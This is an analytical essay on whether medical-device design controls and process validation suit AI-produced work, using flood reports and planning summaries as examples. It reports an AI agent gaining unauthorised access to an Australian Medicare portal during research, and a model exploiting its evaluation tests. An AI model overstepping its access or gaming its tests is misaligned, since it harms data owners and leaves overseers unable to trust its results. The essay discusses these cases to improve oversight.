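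Errors that neither reviewer can see don't affect the estimate. If the document also had ten premise errors that followed from a plan both reviewers accepted, their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 20 when the true total was 30.

AI reviewers are especially likely to share blind spots, even when they are different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

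False alarms and division of labour also push the estimate up. If the 4 errors that only the second reviewer reported were not errors at all, her list should have had 6 entries, and the estimate would fall from 20 to 12, so somebody has to confirm each reported error before calculating the estimate. If the hydrologist looks only for bad assumptions and an AI reviewer looks only for wrong figures, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will produce a huge total even if they have found nearly all the errors.

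Dividing the work may still be the better way to find errors, but the organisation then needs another way to count them. Planting a few faulty premises in the plans and a few wrong figures in the drafts would test each reviewer on the errors they are supposed to catch. It could also reveal the kinds of error that every reviewer misses, because whoever planted the errors knows they are there.

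## Does the device model fit AI-produced work?

The case for copying medical device rules rests on an analogy. Device makers also produce complicated work in which mistakes are costly. They approve requirements early, check the design as it develops, and test the real product before anyone can buy it, so perhaps organisations should treat AI-produced work the same way. The argument works only if the two kinds of work are alike in at least six respects:

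- The work has distinct stages.
- People can write down its requirements.
- Drafts do no harm.
- Release is a recognisable act.
- Independent reviewers exist.
- The cost of review is bearable.

### Two earlier borrowings

Others have applied device rules to AI systems rather than to the work those systems produce. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues proposed that companies audit their AI systems before release and keep an "algorithmic design history file", modelled on a device maker's design file. The file would hold or point to records showing that developers had followed the company's principles and that the system's benefits outweighed its risks. The paper illustrates the idea with an imaginary company, so it is not evidence that such files prevent errors.

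Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have procedures for "design, design control and design verification". The wording resembles that of device regulation, but the article gives less detail about who should review a design.

Under both schemes the AI system is the product, and a company approves it before many people use it, much like a pacemaker. Neither scheme includes a way to review a flood report that the system then writes.

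### Stages and requirements

An agent can plan, calculate and write the flood report in a single run, with no pause for anyone to review the plan. This matters less than it might seem, because the stages of device design are partly artificial too. The firm's plan defines them, and in practice they overlap. The river authority can create a stage by withholding the gauge data until the hydrologist has approved the agent's plan. This wouldn't be worth the trouble for a two-paragraph summary, which a reviewer could read as quickly as a plan for it.

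Writing down the requirements is harder. Tartal explains that the device rules require them to be complete, unambiguous, testable and free of conflicts. "Link every figure to its source" meets that standard, but "mention the uncertainties that matter" does not.

The FDA hasn't solved this problem for AI either. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices such as software that advises patients in conversation. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper never explains how to write requirements for a device whose answers vary, even though the pass marks for the device's tests should come from those requirements.

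The paper does suggest a substitute. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms get such devices cleared, writes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA might compare open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with what a median clinician would do. Likewise, the river authority could ask three hydrologists to write the same report and require the agent's version to be at least as good as the middle one. Doing this for every report would defeat the purpose of using an agent, but it could be an affordable test once or twice a year.

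### Agents act while they draft

Device rules don't apply to early research because a design can't hurt anyone until somebody builds it. But an AI agent can cause harm during research, because it may run programs, log in to websites and send messages before it has written anything for a person to review. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, including non-public files. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government in September.

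The breach happened during background research, one of the earliest stages of the work. A strict review of the finished research would have come too late to prevent the breach and might not have revealed it. An agent can therefore do harm while writing a draft, even if the draft itself is harmless.

Device rules contain a partial answer. A firm must have design controls in place before a clinical study, which is when a prototype can first hurt someone. The equivalent for AI agents is to review what an agent can affect before letting it start work, even on a draft.

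The FDA's discussion paper has a scale that may suit agents better than stages do. Lenz describes it as running from giving information, through directing someone to act and acting under supervision, to acting alone. A second scale measures the consequences of a wrong output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the general idea but warns that makers may design around the boundaries between categories if a small difference in labelling greatly changes their obligations. Defence contractors have a similar incentive to classify a change as minor.

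According to Innolitics, one skill the FDA might test in agents is stopping for human approval before irreversible actions. That could prevent an agent from ordering stone for the embankment, but it might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because opening a file doesn't look irreversible. Frequent requests for approval also wear people out. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), lists "verification fatigue" among the risks of AI devices.

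Restricting which systems an agent can reach seems more dependable. The agent on the flood report needs to read the gauge records and write to its own folder, but it doesn't need an email account or open internet access.

### Is there a release, and an independent reviewer?

Sending the flood report to the board and merging a code change are both clearly releases. But a user can rely on a chatbot's answer as soon as it appears, so a person has no time to check it first. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the discussion paper, mentions conversations that start with general information and gradually become more directive. Nobody can identify exactly when such a conversation becomes advice.

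According to Innolitics, the FDA holds that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less of an instruction. Similarly, writing DRAFT on a document probably doesn't make it a draft if readers have every reason to use it.

There may not be enough independent reviewers to apply the device model to AI-produced work. Under the 1996 device rule, a design review needed only one competent person without direct responsibility for the work. An organisation can usually find such a person for one important report, but not for thousands of outputs a day.

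The people best able to find a device's faults may also be the least independent. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers' groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, though the groups have an obvious interest in passing on the responsibility.

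The FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could do part of the evaluation. Innolitics reports that, under the discussion paper's principles, whoever judges a device's answers, human or AI, should be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying AI model. That requirement would rule out a second copy of the agent that wrote the flood report but allow a rival company's model, even though the rival model might share many of the agent's mistakes.

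### Approved once, or new every time

Device makers can spend a long time reviewing a design because they approve it once and then copy it. If a firm spends 1,000 hours reviewing a design and sells 100,000 units, the review takes 36 seconds per unit. If a river authority spends 1,000 hours reviewing a flood report, all of that time goes into one report. This is the largest difference between device design and most AI-produced work. Each AI output is new, so approving one is only weak evidence that the next is sound.

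Some AI-produced work is still a design in the device maker's sense. For example, staged review makes as much sense for an AI-written program that runs on 100,000 computers as it does for a pacemaker. The authority will use the flood report only once, but so much depends on it that staged review is probably worthwhile anyway.

Design controls are a poor fit for a thousand short summaries of planning applications, each different and useful for one decision. The summaries are more like units from a production line whose raw material keeps changing. Device regulation has separate rules for production, including one for products that nobody can fully inspect.

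### Validating the process instead

Clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485 applies when a manufacturer can't or doesn't check a process's output afterwards, so that faults would appear only in use. The manufacturer must then validate the process itself by showing that it consistently gives the planned results. The manufacturer must also decide in advance when the process must be validated again.

The standard example is sterilisation. Opening a sealed catheter to look for bacteria ruins it, and the usual target is at most a one-in-a-million chance that a unit carries a living microbe. When an audit finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a firm would have to open about 3 million units, and find them all sterile, to show that it meets the target.

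In one common method, engineers instead put about a million hardy bacterial spores into a load, find an exposure to sterilising gas that kills them all, and double that exposure for normal production. Each extra minute kills roughly the same proportion of the surviving spores. If the first half of the cycle reduces a million spores to about one, the second half leaves about a one-in-a-million chance that a spore survives, which meets the target.

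An organisation could similarly show that an AI system reliably writes good planning summaries, and then stop reading each one closely. It would first have to hold constant everything that affects the output, including the model version, instructions, reference files and any automatic checks. The FDA likewise says device makers must evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

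The organisation would then define which applications the system may handle, set a pass mark, and run a trial. In one kind of trial, which the discussion paper calls *shadow deployment*, a device works on real cases but nobody uses its answers. Planning officers would work as before while reviewers strictly checked a sample of the system's summaries. The trial should include repeated runs on the same application because an AI system can give different answers to the same question.

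Validating an AI system would be harder than validating a steriliser. Engineers know how spores die, so they can calculate the effect of doubling an exposure. They have no comparable rule for predicting how often a model will fail on difficult applications from its record on easy ones, so the evidence has to come from the sample. An AI system may also do better in a test than in ordinary work, while a sterilising gas works the same in both. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting its tests, so the trial should resemble ordinary work as closely as possible.

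### What happens when the model changes?

An update to the model puts the whole validation in doubt. The vendor may make the update without consulting its customers, as if a supplier had changed the sterilising gas. In the earlier example, it took 250 hours of checking to show that fewer than 0.1% of figures were wrong. If the vendor updated the model four times a year, full revalidation would take 1,000 hours a year, more than half of one person's working time. New models are usually better overall, but not necessarily at a particular task.

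It takes less work to store some old tasks with known answers and rerun them often. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether nightly reruns would be enough to catch a vendor changing a model without notice. Reruns should detect a large decline in performance. An increase in the error rate from 1% to 2% would be harder to detect, because a set of 300 tasks would produce 6 errors on average instead of 3, and an unchanged model would produce 6 or more about 8% of the time.

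Performance can also decline when the model stays the same. Lenz notes that the device regulation requires new verification after a design change, whereas generative AI may drift without such a change. For example, a system validated on applications for house extensions may do worse when the town starts to receive applications for data centres. Retesting on stored tasks wouldn't reveal this because they predate the change in applications, so someone also has to keep checking a sample of new work.

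Under US regulation, a device manufacturer can agree on changes with the FDA in advance. It submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The FDA introduced the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

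*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that of 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had one of these plans. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), 90% of the plans reported a list of modifications, but only 72% reported all four elements that the FDA recommends: the list, how the manufacturer will carry out the changes, how it will tell users, and what the effects might be.

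Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and think unidentified barriers remain. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices. Others may not know in advance what they'll want to change, in which case this kind of plan can't help them.

The river authority could write its own plan. It might accept a new model version if the version passes the stored tasks and a reviewer finds no errors in 120 fresh figures, and otherwise go back to the old version. This works only if the vendor announces updates and keeps the old version available, so the contract should require both. IMDRF lists declining performance after changes to a third party's model as a risk for device makers too.

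### Less proof before release, more monitoring after

In the discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before it goes on sale, in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. As Arnold & Porter describes it, manufacturers might periodically repeat the original tests, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The paper isn't binding, and Covington thinks a formal policy could be months or years away.

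Innolitics, which has lobbied for this exchange since 2024, argues that a study done months before launch covers only one model version and one group of patients. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy would profit from the change, but it has a point about devices that accept any question, because no set of tests can include every question people might ask.

One objection to monitoring is that it finds a fault only after somebody has been exposed to it. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recall events, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Supporters of monitoring could argue that this shows faults are found quickly, and opponents could reply that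 testing before sale should have found them. It would help to know how many patients each fault affected before the recall.

The extra monitoring also might not happen. MedTech Dive reports that device industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements in an earlier consultation. If companies got the lighter approval and then resisted the monitoring, patients would be worse off than they are now. Lenz says the FDA has suggested a similar exchange before but has been reluctant to make it. More than 500 comments on the discussion paper offer widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

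For AI-produced work, the device model's exchange has the same limits as releasing first and correcting fast. A planning officer who spots a wrong address in a summary can correct it that day, but monitoring an embankment would reveal that its height is wrong only when a flood comes.

### When one last check is nearly enough

Some work needs hardly any review until it is finished. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic made the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second would take a person more than six months without a break.

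Verifying the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day, and the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified it as correct the next afternoon in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Drafts of a proof are harmless, and Lean rejects a wrong step however convincing it looks. The FDA's objection to relying on final inspection doesn't apply either, because a proof covers every case, while tests cover only some of the conditions a device will meet.

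People still had to check several things, most importantly that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Mathlib already had a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The community copied that statement into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

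They also had to rule out hidden assumptions and faults in the checking software. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that separately written checking programs accepted it. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, so the checks were not fully independent of the proof's maker. But dozens of other people compiled the proof, and the Lean community blog lists checkers from several third parties.

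Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis, about functions called Dirichlet L-functions, for which it had its own formal statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that examines the statements clause by clause, shows how much depends on a single symbol. One clause applies only to numbers greater than zero. If it read "greater than or equal to zero", it would include known exceptions, and the statement would be false. Somebody would notice that mistake, because Lean would never accept a proof of the statement. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a clause that excluded too much could leave a weaker statement that is true and much easier to prove, and a checking program would accept the proof.

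A wrong statement would be a premise error, so even this proof needed a check that final inspection could not replace. The check was manageable because the statements are completely precise and only about twenty lines long, and because experts had already studied the most important one. Few other tasks are like this. For the flood report, a program can confirm that the totals add up and the figures match their sources, but nobody can define the right height for an embankment in twenty lines of Lean.

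### Which device rules carry over?

The river authority could apply most of the design controls to the flood report with few changes. For its planning summaries, it would do better to validate the process and keep sampling the results.

| Device rule | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the requirements before detailed work starts | Unchanged | Later work inherits a premise error whoever does that work |
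| Include a competent reviewer who had no part in the work | Unchanged | Authors overlook their own mistakes, and so do copies of the same model |
| Keep a file of decisions and changes | Unchanged | Much of the evidence about an agent's work is in its logs |
| Leave early research uncontrolled | Needs altering | The freedom should cover what an agent writes, not what it can reach |
| Compare the result with written requirements | Needs altering | Some requirements can be expressed only by comparison with a competent person's work |
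| Review every change after approval | Needs altering | The rule must include updates that the model's vendor makes |
| Validate a process whose output nobody can fully inspect | Needs altering | The trial needs a large sample, and an update may mean repeating it |
| Approve a design once and then copy it | Fails for one-off outputs | Each output can contain new errors |
| Verify again only after a design change | Fails | Performance can decline without one |
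| Hold the product back until someone approves it | Fails for live conversation | People can rely on each answer as soon as it appears |
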